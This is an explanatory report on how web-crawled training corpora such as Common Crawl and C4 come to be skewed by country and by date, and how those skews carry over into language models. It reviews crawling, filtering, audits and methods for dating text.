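# Geographic and temporal skew in web-scraped text corpora, and how it carries over into language models

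## How web pages become training text, and how a skew is passed on

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. It learns these probabilities from a corpus, a very large collection of documents. In the openly described corpora, most of the documents are web pages, and they are spread unevenly across the countries where people use the models and across recent and older years. A geographic skew is a mismatch between where a corpus's text comes from and where the model's users live. It may be why someone in Leeds or Lagos gets American spellings. A temporal skew is a mismatch between the dates of the text and the date of use. It may be why someone gets tax advice that was right four years ago.

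Most of what researchers know about the process concerns Common Crawl, a California nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives them away. Its October 2026 release alone contains 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *Blog*. A Mozilla Foundation study cited on Common Crawl's *About* page found that at least 64% of 47 large language models from 2019 to 2023 had trained on filtered versions of the archive. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also run their own crawlers, and leading companies increasingly disclose nothing about their training text. Researchers therefore have to infer the process for the best-known commercial models from the open ones.

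### From website to model

The first step is selection. A crawler is a program that downloads pages and collects the links on them. A typical month's pages link to more than 25 billion distinct addresses, according to Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, a set of lecture slides by the archive's main crawl engineer, and the crawler fetches two or three billion. Since 2017 Common Crawl has rationed its visits by harmonic centrality, a score that measures how close a website sits to all the others in the network of links:

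H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x), summed over all other sites y

Here d(y, x) is the number of links on the shortest path from y to x. A site that links directly to x adds 1 to the score, a site two links away adds ½, and a site three links away adds ⅓. If 100 sites link directly to x and 1,000 more are two links away, x scores at least 600. A domain's rank by this score determines how many of its addresses the crawl can include (wikipedia.org is one domain). In 2022 the limit ranged from 1,000 addresses for each domain in the long tail up to 35 million for each of the top domains, on a logarithmic scale. According to Baack's interviews with the staff, an address also gets a higher priority if it is new or if the crawler has not visited it for a while.

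The formula does not refer to countries, but it gives priority to sites that many other sites already link to, which narrows the range of sites crawled. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) simulated a crawl that could fetch only a tenth of the available pages. Taking hosts (single site names, such as en.wikipedia.org) in order of centrality reached 223 top-level domains (endings such as .uk or .ng), while taking them in random order reached 422. Ostendorff also estimated that the real crawl of early 2024 had discovered but not fetched some 58 million pages that a quality classifier would probably have kept. Addresses in .uk made up 23% of these pages, from 6.1% of the hosts. The estimate assumes that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones, which nobody has checked by fetching them. The estimated gap in .uk coverage is still sizeable,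 and it may well persist because hosts' centrality ranks change little. Over about 15 months, the old and new rankings correlated at 0.85 or more.

The crawler runs from a data centre in Northern Virginia, and each request carries a header that asks for American English first. Nagel lists both among the reasons why English is "potentially overrepresented", because a multilingual site may return its English version or the version it keeps for American visitors, and nearby servers answer faster. The same defaults could also favour American English over British, if a retailer with separate American and British pages returns the American one. Nagel doesn't estimate the size of these effects. The speed argument looks weak for Britain. Sites on .uk took 981 milliseconds per 100 kibibytes, against 651 for .us, but British pages were smaller, so both took about 895 milliseconds per page. The argument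 is stronger for India (1,382 milliseconds per page) and Indonesia (1,737).

Common Crawl has tried to correct for the dominance of English. In December 2024 it began inviting speakers of other languages to submit web addresses. This should improve coverage of languages such as Malayalam and Finnish, but it does nothing directly for Nigerian or Indian English.

Common Crawl has changed how it selects pages. From 2008 to 2012 its crawler used PageRank, an older measure of link importance. From 2013 it relied on lists of addresses donated by the search engine blekko, and from 2017 on harmonic centrality. In Common Crawl's yearly figures, European country endings rose from 4.7% of pages in 2015 to 25.8% in 2018, while .com and .net fell from 76% to 54%. The web itself can hardly have changed that fast, so a researcher who compares a 2015 snapshot (one periodic release of the archive) with a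 2018 snapshot is comparing two selection methods as well as two dates. There are smaller changes too, such as .uk's share of pages, which was 2.4% in 2021, 0.8% in 2023 and 2.1% in 2024.

Selection also skews a corpus in time, though less obviously. A snapshot's date records when the crawler collected the pages, and many of them are old. Of the 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), only 0.7 billion had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, and even a new address can lead to old text. Old pages also disappear. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) found that about 27% of addresses on German university sites turn over each year, a half-life of some 2.2 years. At a constant rate, only about 4% would last a decade, but the rate is probably not constant. In *Measuring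 What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Celikkanat and Foppiano (2026) could fit the record of successive crawls only by separating a persistent core of well-linked sites from a short-lived shell around it. The older text that a crawl finds today therefore comes disproportionately from the kind of site that lasts. The crawler also returns less and less often to pages that never change, as Common Crawl (2026) explains in a note on coverage, so a single snapshot is skewed towards pages that do.

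Next, text extraction software strips the markup from each page and keeps the words. This step should add little geographic skew, but it loses evidence about place and time. Common Crawl stores the server's headers, which may include the date a page was last changed, in a metadata file separate from the plain text, so a developer who downloads only the text never sees them.

Developers then filter the pages and discard most of them. Baack lists the usual tools: language-identification filters, which remove pages that do not appear to be in the wanted language; lists of forbidden words and simple rules, such as keeping only lines that end in a punctuation mark; and classifiers trained to recognise pages that resemble a reference collection. The choice of reference can introduce both a geographic and a temporal skew. For Pile-CC, a filtered version of Common Crawl, the research group EleutherAI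 used as its reference the text of pages shared on Reddit up to April 2020 with at least three upvotes. Baack describes Reddit's users as a fairly homogeneous group, and the reference could not include pages about later events. How far this lowers the score of a British or a recent page has to be measured. Even the direction of the effect is hard to predict, because different classifiers can favour different pages. Ostendorff compared median scores for English and non-English hosts. The quality classifier of the DCLM corpus gave English hosts 0.0005 and the others 0.29, while one from Nemotron-CC, another open corpus, gave them 0.49 and 0.37. Because the comparison is between languages, it does not show how either classifier treats varieties of English, but it does show that quality classifiers do not all have the same bias.

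Removing duplicates mainly affects the temporal skew. About half of the addresses in a monthly crawl have appeared in an earlier one, according to the crawl engineer whom Baack interviewed. Yet when Common Crawl compares fingerprints of the pages' content, it finds almost no overlap between months, probably because any change to a page, such as a new advertisement, produces a new fingerprint. A developer who merges many snapshots and deletes only exact copies will therefore keep many versions of a long-lived page. If the developer also deletes near-copies, only one version remains, and the rule for choosing it determines whether it is the oldest or the newest.

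The last step before training is mixing, in which developers decide which snapshots to use and how much to add from other sources, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers or books that are out of copyright, each with its own mix of countries and decades. *Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each (a token is a word or piece of a word), all from the same cleaned crawl, and varied only the share of pages from central and peripheral hosts. A half-and-half mixture averaged 41.4% on 23 tests, against 39.8% for pages picked uniformly at random. Central hosts helped with symbolic reasoning, and peripheral ones with factual knowledge and common sense. The experiment did not sort pages by country, so it is not evidence of geographic skew, but it supports the premise that proportions in the text affect the trained model.

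Training begins with pretraining, its largest stage, in which the model learns to predict each next token in the corpus. The resulting base model then goes through post-training on instructions, example dialogues and people's judgments of which answer is better. Post-training can add geographic and temporal skew of its own, whatever the web pages contained, because the people who write and judge the examples live in particular places and follow a house style at a particular date.

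### Three places and three dates

"Where a page comes from" can mean where its author lives, which country the website serves, or where the server is. These often differ, as when a journalist in Nigeria writes for a British newspaper whose website is hosted in Virginia. The spelling will depend on the journalist or the paper's house style, and the facts left unexplained will depend on what the paper's readers are expected to know. The server's location has little to do with either, though it is among the easiest things to look up. The domain ending is also easy to check, but 45% of the pages Common Crawl collected in early 2026 were under .com or .net, which cannot be mapped to a region.

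The date a text was written can also differ from the date it was collected and from the model's training cutoff, after which the developer adds no more text. One of Nagel's slides reproduces the archive's record for the home page of a Nordic research group. The crawler collected the page on 9 December 2022, but the server listed its last change as 12 January 2021. Some of the sentences may be older still, since that date marks only the latest edit. A model with a cutoff in 2023 could have learned from this page as part of a "December 2022" snapshot. The record also includes the server's numerical address and a web address ending in .eu, but it has no field for the author's location.

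### Why a model inherits proportions

Take a corpus with text from several regions. The probability that a given word comes next, after a given context, is then a weighted average:

p(word | context) = Σ P(region | context) × p(word | context, region)

The sum runs over the regions. The first factor is the region's weight, which is the share of the context's occurrences in the corpus that come from writers in that region. The second factor describes how those writers continue the context. The equation is an ordinary identity of probability and holds for any corpus. It is relevant to language models because the average penalty for bad predictions in pretraining is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus, so training pushes the model towards those frequencies. A real model matches them only approximately, but the approximation should be good for a common word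 in a common sort of sentence.

Suppose that 75% of the text is American and 25% British, that both mention colours equally often, and that each always uses its own country's spelling. If the context doesn't indicate a place, the weights are 75 and 25, and the model gives "color" a probability of 75%, so far copying the skew without increasing it.

Generating text can enlarge the skew. A program that draws words at random according to the model's probabilities will write "color" three times in four. A program that always picks the most likely word will write "color" every time, so the British spelling, which makes up a quarter of the corpus, never appears. Many systems fall between these two, using a setting called temperature to sharpen the probabilities. At a temperature of one half, odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1, and "color" appears 90% of the time.

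Context in the prompt can offset this skew. Suppose the prompt contains a word that is 50 times more common in British text than in American, perhaps the name of a British institution. By Bayes' rule, the odds for Britain rise from 1:3 to 50:3, which raises the British share to about 94%. A word only three times more common in British text would make the two equally likely. The effect also depends on the starting odds. With 95% American text, the same 50-fold clue raises the British share to only about 72%.

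The skew therefore matters most when the context does not reveal the place, as is often the case in ordinary use. A request for a cover letter or a recipe seldom mentions a country. Standard English can also read much the same across countries for several sentences, so a British user can type a long question without giving a strong clue to where they are.

The formula also works with years in place of regions. If 60% of the sentences in a corpus that name the holder of some office date from the predecessor's time, then with no date in the context, the model gives the predecessor a probability of 60% and the current holder 40%. A program that always picks the most likely word will wrongly name the predecessor every time, even though 40% of those sentences name the current holder. Recent facts start at a disadvantage because people have had less time to write about them.

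### What a mismatch costs

Researchers usually measure a mismatch by its effect on loss, the penalty that a model incurs for each token it has to predict. If the model gave the actual next token a probability p, the loss is −log₂ p bits. Averaged over a test text, this is the cross-entropy, and it splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = entropy of the test text + Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the test text

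If q stands for the true probabilities in the test text and p for the model's, the entropy is −Σ q log₂ q. It measures how unpredictable the text is in itself, and no model's average loss can be lower. The divergence, Σ q log₂(q/p), is the loss added by the model's wrong probabilities. It is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise.

In the spelling example, a British test text always has "colour", so its entropy at that point is zero and the whole loss is divergence. The model trained on the 75/25 corpus gave "colour" a probability of one quarter, so its loss is 2 bits. A model trained on an even mix would have a loss of 1 bit. For "color" in American text, the first model's loss is 0.42 bits and the second's is 1 bit. Averaged over a test text with the same 75/25 split as the corpus, the skewed model's loss is 0.81 bits and the even one's is 1 bit. The skewed model is better by this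 measure, so a developer who tests on held-out pages from the same crawl will see no problem.

Perplexity puts the average loss on another scale by taking its exponential, or 2 to the power of the loss when the unit is bits. "Colour" therefore has a perplexity of 4 under the skewed mix and 2 under the even one. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing between.

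Both measures can mislead in two ways. A higher loss on Nigerian than on American news does not by itself demonstrate a skew, because the Nigerian articles may have higher entropy, for example if they contain more names or repeat less. A cleaner measure is excess loss, which is the model's loss on a test text minus the loss on the same text of a model trained on text from the test's own place or period. The subtraction cancels the entropy and leaves an estimate of the loss caused by the mismatch between training and test text, provided the two models are otherwise alike. Averaging can also hide a skew. If one token in 200 has a distinctively British form, an extra loss of 2 bits on each of those tokens adds only 0.01 bits to the average, which barely changes the perplexity, even though a British reader would notice the spelling at once.

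### What each kind of study can show

An audit of a corpus counts pages by country or by year. This estimates the overall weights of regions and periods in the mixture formula, and counting before and after a filter can identify the step that changed them. Because an audit involves no trained model, it cannot establish what a model does with those weights. That also depends on how much the context reveals about a text's region and period. Comparisons of word use, such as the share of "colour" against "color", work even on text that has lost its address and date. But word frequencies vary for several reasons. For example, an Australian may use a British spelling, and a word can become more common because its topic did.

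Training experiments come closest to establishing cause. Researchers train otherwise identical models on text from different years or countries and attribute the difference in behaviour to the text. Because these experiments are expensive, most use small models, which may rely on rough proportions in their training text where a larger model would use a faint clue in the prompt. Tests of finished models examine the systems people actually use, and can show that a chatbot writes American English or assumes American law when nobody has mentioned a country. But the chatbot has already been through filtering, mixing, pretraining and post-training, and researchers cannot tell from its answers alone which of these stages is responsible.

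Tracing studies look for that missing link, for instance by comparing a base model with its post-trained version or by searching an open corpus for the text behind an answer. They depend on developers releasing the intermediate models and the data, which few of the largest companies do. Trials of remedies test whether changing the data, the training or the prompt improves the output, but an improvement does not identify the cause of the skew. For example, telling a model that the user is in Britain may well make it write "colour", whether the American spelling came from the web pages or from the people who graded its answers.

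## Audits of where the pages come from and which are filtered out

To measure geographic skew, an audit has to assign each page to a country, but few web pages state one. Researchers have relied on the location of the server, the ending of the web address, or the places named in the owner's description of the site. Estimates of a country's share of a corpus can differ by a factor of thirty depending on which of these is used, so they are hard to interpret without knowing the method.

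### Three clues to a page's country

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) was one of the first audits to count pages by server location. It examined C4, an English corpus that Google researchers had made by filtering the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Dodge and colleagues drew 175,000 web addresses at random and looked up each server in a database that matches IP addresses to countries. Servers in the United States held 51.3% of the pages. Four countries with very large English-speaking populations hosted few pages. India had 3.4% as many as the United States (about 3,000 in the sample), the Philippines 0.1% (about 90), Pakistan 0.06% (about 50) and Nigeria 0.03% (about 30).

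In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) repeated the server-location lookup with 100,000 web addresses from each of five corpora: C4, the English part of its multilingual successor mC4, OSCAR, RedPajama and a collection of image captions. Servers in the United States generally held most of the pages, and servers in other English-speaking countries held most of the rest. The corpora overlap, which weakens the evidence from their agreement. RedPajama includes C4, for example, and the two have almost the same number of distinct domains (15.66 and 15.67 million). Elazar and colleagues examined five other corpora, including the Pile, but these do not include the web addresses needed for the lookup.

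A server lookup misplaces any author whose site is hosted abroad, so a blogger in Lagos who uses an American blogging service is counted as American. Large sites also keep copies in several countries and serve each reader from a nearby one, so an auditor in the United States may find an American address for a page that a reader in Lagos gets from elsewhere. A lookup would assign the location of Google's servers to all of the roughly 90,700 patents in C4 from Google's patent site, the corpus's largest single source, although 4,554 of them came from the Japanese patent office and 2,283 from the Chinese one, mostly in machine translation.

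The ending of a web address is more closely tied to the people who run the site. In *Mapping Languages*, Dunn (2020) treats a page under .ca as Canadian, assuming that someone in Canada produced it, wherever that person grew up. Dunn has to drop .com and other endings without a country, along with several that belong to small countries but are used for other purposes, such as .ai, .io and .tv. In the five corpora that Elazar and colleagues located, .com alone accounts for between 60.1% and 77.5% of documents. Dunn and Adams (2020) point out in *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* that American organisations make little use of .us, while Estonian ones use their national ending heavily, so the method probably overrepresents Estonia and underrepresents the United States.

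In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied the pages on which site owners describe themselves. From 24 Common Crawl snapshots of 2020 to 2023, they collected 10.3 million websites that had a page with "about", "about-me", "about-us" or "bio" in its address, and paired each of these pages with another from the same site. They kept only text that a language filter rated more than 50% likely to be English. The program Mordecai3 then found the place names on each about page and matched them to gazetteer entries based on the surrounding words, so that "Alexandria, Virginia" is matched to the United States instead of Egypt. Each site was assigned the country that its about page mentioned most often. This worked for 63.2% of the sites, compared with only 10.38% for country-code domain endings.

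Lucy and colleagues checked 200 about pages by hand and report that 91.0% of the country labels were accurate, meaning that the page mentioned a place in the labelled country. Such a mention does not always connect the owner to that country, since a shop may list the countries it ships to and a travel blogger the countries on an itinerary. The annotators also judged whether the owner came from, lived in or worked in the labelled country, which was true for only 79.5% of the labels. Using the first country on the page instead of the most frequent one would have lowered this to 65.2%. If 79.5% of the labels are right in this stricter sense, the method correctly places about half of all the sites, still nearly five times as many as country-code domain endings can.

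By this method, about 3.0 million of the 6.5 million located sites are American (46%), 803,000 are British (12%) and 335,000 are Indian (5%), followed by Canada with 306,000 and Australia with 269,000. The American share is not far from the 51.3% that Dodge and colleagues found using server locations, but the two methods differ much more for poorer countries. India has 11% as many sites as the United States by this method, and 3.4% as many pages by server location. For Nigeria, which has 30,000 sites, the figures are 1% and 0.03%. The counts are not strictly comparable, because AboutMe counts sites and the C4 audit counts pages that survived filtering. American sites may have more pages each, but only a very large difference in size would produce Nigeria's thirtyfold gap, and the filters that researchers have tested remove far too few pages to explain it. Most Nigerian sites are probably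 hosted on foreign servers. Counting them as Nigerian barely changes the American share because there are so few of them.

Both counts also come from crawls of particular years, and a country's share can change considerably from one year to the next, as .uk's did between 2021 and 2024.

### Web text and population

Dunn has compared web text with United Nations population figures using two corpora made from Common Crawl, in which pages are assigned to countries by their country-code domains. The smaller corpus has 16.65 billion words from the 2014 to 2017 crawls, and the larger has 423 billion words from March 2014 to June 2019. Both cover all languages, and English makes up about 31% of the larger one.

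| Region | Share of world population | Share of words, smaller corpus | Share of words, larger corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 5.7% | 14.6% | 33.6% |
| Eastern Europe | 2.4% | 27.4% | 15.3% |
| North America | 4.8% | 1.4% | 12.2% |
| East Asia | 22.3% | 13.2% | 11.6% |
| South Asia | 23.3% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Southeast Asia | 8.4% | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Africa | 14.5% | 3.7% | 1.7% |

In the larger corpus, Western Europe has almost 40 times as much text per person as South Asia. *Global Syntactic Variation in Seven Languages* (Dunn, 2021) reports a shortfall of African text in the smaller corpus. That shortfall is worse in the larger corpus because the number of African words grew more slowly than the number of European words.

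The two corpora also differ from each other, although the same researcher located the pages in the same way. Their word counts by country correlate at only 0.294. The larger corpus accepts web addresses in non-Latin scripts, has a better length threshold for languages such as Chinese, and allows more pages from each country before a cap applies. Common Crawl's shift towards European country-code domains may also have contributed to the difference, since about 36% of the raw pages behind the larger corpus date from 2018 and 2019. Because of the cap, both corpora probably understate the amount of text from the countries that have the most.

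The collection method evidently has a large effect on how closely the amount of web text from each country correlates with the amount of Twitter text. Dunn and Adams found almost no correlation (0.05) and took this as a strong indication that the two sources represent different populations, whatever the collection method. Dunn overturned that conclusion by finding a correlation of 0.554 with a larger web corpus and a larger sample of tweets.

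Population alone only loosely predicts how much web text a country has. In the smaller corpus, the correlation across countries is 0.39. It rises to 0.49 when Dunn and Adams adjust population for internet access and falls to 0.28 when they adjust it for GDP per person. In the larger corpus, the correlation is 0.431 for population alone and 0.573 for population weighted by both internet access and GDP per person. Even this best estimate accounts for only about a third of the variation between countries (r² = 0.33). Much of the rest could come from differences in how often countries use their own domain endings, since .us is rare and Estonia's ending is common. In that case, it reflects how pages are assigned to countries more than how much text each country produces.

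### What a fair share would be

Whether a corpus over-represents a country depends on the baseline used. World population is a reasonable baseline for a multilingual corpus such as Dunn's, but a poor one for an English corpus, because matching it would require more text from China than from the United States, Britain and Nigeria together. Dodge and colleagues used the number of English speakers, which fits C4 better, though estimates of that number depend on how well someone must speak English to be included.

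Dunn's adjusted figure, the "digital population", comes closer to the number of people who could have written a web page. A country of 100 million with half its people online counts as 50 million. The adjustment helps explain a skew but is less useful for judging one. People who came online late have had little time to write anything, and by this measure the resulting shortage of text looks normal, even if they now use chatbots every day. The access figures are also dated, since Dunn took them from a 2011 United Nations publication, three years older than the earliest pages in either corpus.

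If the concern is a mismatch between the text and the people who use the model, it makes sense to compare the text with the expected users. The developer of a tutoring program for British schools would want mostly British text, whatever Britain's share of the world's population. The developer of a general chatbot would need usage figures for each country, which outsiders seldom have. Current usage can also be misleading, because people who get poor answers may stop using the model. A low share of Nigerian users might then seem to justify including little Nigerian text.

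Whether British text is underrepresented depends on the measure. Lucy and colleagues located about 12 websites per thousand people in Britain and 9 in the United States, based on populations of about 67 million and 333 million. They call these two countries, together with Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the "core" English-speaking countries. Britain has about 14% of the five countries' people and 18% of their located sites. A corpus balanced by population across the five would therefore contain slightly less British text than the web already does, and a user in Leeds would still get American spellings, mainly because Americans outnumber Britons. India has only 0.24 sites per thousand people. Even if just one Indian in ten counts as an English speaker, that is 2.4 per thousand speakers. Nigeria has 0.14 per thousand people, so a user in Lagos is at a disadvantage by almost any measure.

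### What language filters remove

The sites in AboutMe had passed only one loose language filter, so Lucy and colleagues could use them to test how stricter filtering affects each region. They ran ten filters separately on one random page from each site. Four identify the language (fastText, CLD2, CLD3 and langdetect). Four are quality classifiers that score a page by how closely it resembles a reference collection, and another measures how well a simple language model trained on Wikipedia predicts the page. The tenth is the set of rules, covering features such as length and repetition, used to filter training data for Gopher, a DeepMind language model. For most of the scoring filters, the test removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. Because of tied scores, it removed only 5.2% for CLD2 and 8.7% for langdetect.

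CLD2 removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, where more than four in five of the located sites are British. Lucy and colleagues examined the paragraphs that the language filters did not recognise as English and found two causes. The filters sometimes mislabelled English text, especially if it contained the names of products, people or places from countries where English is not the main language. Other pages were in more than one language, because the writer switched between languages or included a translation. Developers usually apply these filters to whole documents, so a filter can remove a page's English text along with the Chinese translation below it.

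The 2.4 figure overstates the effect in practice, at least for this filter. The test removed every page that CLD2 scored below 0.99, but the Pile's developers set their CLD2 limit at 0.50, though some limits are strict. The version of mC4 that Elazar and colleagues audited had raised its limit from 0.70 to 0.96. The filter also removed few pages in total. If it removed 5% of pages from Northern Europe, it would remove 12% from Eastern Asia, leaving 95% and 88%. Eastern Asia would then lose about 7% of its weight relative to Northern Europe. Gopher's rules had an effect of about the same size, removing 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe, which left 69% and 74%. Both effects are small compared with the differences in how much text each region has before filtering.

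These effects could add up, however, because developers apply several filters in a row, whereas Lucy and colleagues tested each one alone. If five filters each independently reduced a region's weight by 7%, the region would lose about 30% of its weight in total. The test may also understate the effect of language filters, since the sample already excluded the pages that fastText rated least English.

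A region might also lose pages because of what its sites are about. In Eastern Asia, 29.2% of the located sites were in a group mostly about manufacturing equipment, which filters scored low. To separate topic from place, Lucy and colleagues fitted a regression for each scoring filter, predicting a page's score from its topic, its length, whether the owner was an individual or an organisation, the continent, and whether the country was one of the five core English-speaking ones. The table combines their estimates for continent and core status. Each number is the predicted difference in score between a page and an otherwise similar page from an African site, in standard deviations of the filter's score. Higher scores mean the filter is more likely to keep the page.

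| Filter | American site | British site | Asian site |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText (language) | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
| CLD2 (language) | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
| CLD3 (language) | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.17 |
| langdetect (language) | 0.03 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Predictability from Wikipedia | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia | −0.14 | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| Resemblance to pages Wikipedia cites | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
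| Resemblance to pages shared on Reddit | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia, Reddit links and books | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.00 |

Topic therefore does not fully explain why Asian pages get low language scores. All four language filters still scored them 0.1 to 0.26 standard deviations below American and British pages. By contrast, three of the quality classifiers in the last four rows gave American pages slightly lower scores than Asian pages of the same topic and length.

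No filter scored American pages more than 0.02 above British ones, and several scored British pages higher. These filters therefore probably account for little of the American dominance that a British user meets. The estimates are rough, though. The British figure relies on a Europe-wide average, which could hide any difference in how a filter treats British pages and those from neighbouring countries. The regressions also explain little of the variation in scores, from under 1% for CLD2 to 17.5% for fastText.

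Lucy and colleagues also tested whether filters give higher scores to pages from countries with a larger gross domestic product. Three filters showed a weak correlation across countries, but no significant correlation remained without China, which has a huge economy and often the highest removal rate. This is only weak evidence against a bias towards wealth, because the test used total GDP, on which India ranks far above Switzerland. GDP per person would be more informative.

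### Quality filters and blocklists

The reference collections help explain why British pages do not do badly in filtering. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined OpenWebText, an open imitation of the Reddit-linked pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. Its two largest sources are the BBC and the Guardian, both British, with 1.5% of the documents each, followed by the Washington Post and the New York Times. A classifier trained to recognise this collection should score British news highly, though it may give a British plumber's website a lower score.

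Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether a quality filter scores text differently depending on where in a country it comes from. They rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, a logistic regression that uses a page's words to estimate the probability that it is high quality. They trained it with equal amounts of Wikipedia, OpenWebText and books as good examples and a random sample of Common Crawl as bad examples. They then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and linked each school to official data on its area. School newspapers suit this test because they belong to the same genre everywhere and their location is known.

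Articles from larger schools and from richer, more educated and more urban areas received higher average scores. With the other factors held constant, articles from a school in a wholly rural county would score 6.9 percentage points lower on average than those from a school in a wholly urban county. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a score 1 point higher, as was a 17-point increase in the percentage of adults with a degree. These effects are modest, and all the measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. However, several of these effects would combine to lower the scores of a school in a poor, rural area with few graduates.

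Subject matter had a much larger influence. Opinion pieces wholly about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Topic also strongly affected the scores of 12,100 essays written for an exam in English as a foreign language. Essays on a question about advertising scored more than 50 points above those on any other question, while the filter's scores correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks. A filter of this kind sorts mainly by topic, but it can still change a corpus's geography because people in different places write about different things, as the equipment makers of Eastern Asia show.

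C4's developers used a blunter filter, which dropped any page containing a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. According to Dodge and colleagues, this removed about 8% of the documents that had passed the other filters but 21% of the tokens, presumably because a long page is more likely to include a listed word. Only 31% of the removed documents in their sample belonged to groups that were largely sexual in content. Others concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

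Dodge and colleagues checked whose English the blocklist removed by using a model that estimates dialect from a text's words. Its developers had trained it on 60 million tweets with known locations and on US census data on race and ethnicity. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents the model classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

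Despite these large differences in removal rates, the blocklist explains little of how rare these dialects are in C4. African American English makes up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and the removal rates imply that it would have made up only about 0.11% without the blocklist. Earlier filters may have removed more of it, or people may use more standard English on web pages than in tweets. The dialect model could also miss it in texts that are longer and more formal than those it was trained on. The model has no category for British, Indian or Nigerian English, so these figures don't show how the blocklist affected them.

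## Audits of when the pages were written

Few web pages carry a trustworthy date of writing. *iCrawl* (2016), a paper on collecting fresh web content, notes that pages offer no reliable metadata about their creation, and the dates that do appear come in many formats. Training corpora usually lack even those dates. According to a comparison in *CORTEX* (2026), C4 and three newer open corpora (FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC) were built without extracting metadata such as publication dates. Auditors must therefore use substitutes, most of which tend to make text look newer than it is.

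### Substitutes for a date of writing

Some web servers report when a page last changed. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, found this date for only about 17% of pages in snapshots from 2019 and 2023, and many of the dates were useless. Thompson compared them with the time of the crawler's visit for 7.4 million pages collected on two days in September 2023. The two times were identical for 53% of the pages and within three seconds of each other for 70%. Presumably the server assembled these pages when the crawler requested them, so even a ten-year-old article would carry the date of the crawl.

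News sites and blogs often put a date in the web address (for example, /2019/04/12/) or in the page's code. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a project that tests forecasting systems on past events, used the code to date articles from Common Crawl's separate news archive. It used a publication date for 58.6% of them and a modification date for 28.3%, and fell back on the crawl date for the other 13.1%. News pages are probably the easiest to date, since a business such as a plumber has little reason to put dates on its website.

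Another option is to look up when another crawler first found the page's address. *Carbon Dating The Web* (2013) used the date Google first crawled a page, on the grounds that search engines find new pages soon after publication. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit that has saved copies of web pages since 1996, provides a similar public record.

The snapshot date is the easiest date to obtain. *SciTBERT* (2026), a family of models meant to represent successive years, uses it to date pages from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. This keeps later text out of the earlier models, because no page can be newer than its snapshot. But the snapshot date is a poor estimate of a page's age, because snapshots contain so many old pages. Comparisons between years also pick up changes in the crawler. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*,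 found that the number of distinct hosts doubled in FineWeb and tripled in DCLM and Nemotron-CC in 2017, when Common Crawl expanded its coverage. Such changes in coverage may also explain some of the drift in vocabulary and topics between snapshots.

### The age of C4

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues dated C4's pages by looking up when the Internet Archive had first indexed a random sample of one million of their web addresses. The Archive had indexed only about 65% of C4's addresses. Of the pages they could date, 92% were first indexed between 2011 and 2019, the year of the snapshot behind C4. The rest formed a long tail, including a "non-trivial" amount of text from 10 to 20 years before the crawl.

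Late indexing makes some pages look newer than they are. The Archive sometimes first captures a page many months after its creation, so a page from 2010 may count as one from 2011. Since it can never capture a page before it exists, the share of pages created before 2011 is probably higher than 8%. Text can also be older than its page. If Google put one of C4's many patents online in 2015, the method would date it to 2015 at the earliest, even if it was written in 1995. Editing causes the opposite error, because an address that the Archive first captured in 2008 may hold text that its owner rewrote in 2018.

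The addresses without a date are a bigger problem. Pages from 2011 to 2019 would account for 95% of C4 if all of those addresses belonged to that period, and 60% if none did. Neither extreme is likely, but the 92% figure describes only the part of C4 that the Archive had found.

### Matching a model to dated versions of Wikipedia

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) estimated the date of the text a model had learned from. They used sources that have dated versions, mainly Wikipedia, which keeps every revision of every article. They defined a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version the model matches best. A model can therefore have one effective cutoff for Wikipedia and another for the tax code, and both can differ from the single cutoff its developer reports.

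They collected some 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023, which makes 85 versions of each article. For every version, they measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens. They then averaged the results for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%, and rescaled the averages:

relative perplexity in month m = (P(m) − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

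P(m) is the average for month m, and P_min and P_max are the lowest and highest monthly averages for that model. The month that scores 0 is the effective cutoff. The method works because training on a text lowers a model's perplexity on that text and on close copies of it. If the corpus contains mostly 2019 versions of the articles, perplexity should be lowest on those versions.

Models trained on different corpora had their minimum in different years. Some versions of an article may be easier to predict regardless of the training text, but that alone would push every model towards the same month. The method also gave consistent dates across model sizes, from 460 million to 12 billion parameters in one family and from 7 to 65 billion in another. As few as 100 articles were enough to reproduce the full result.

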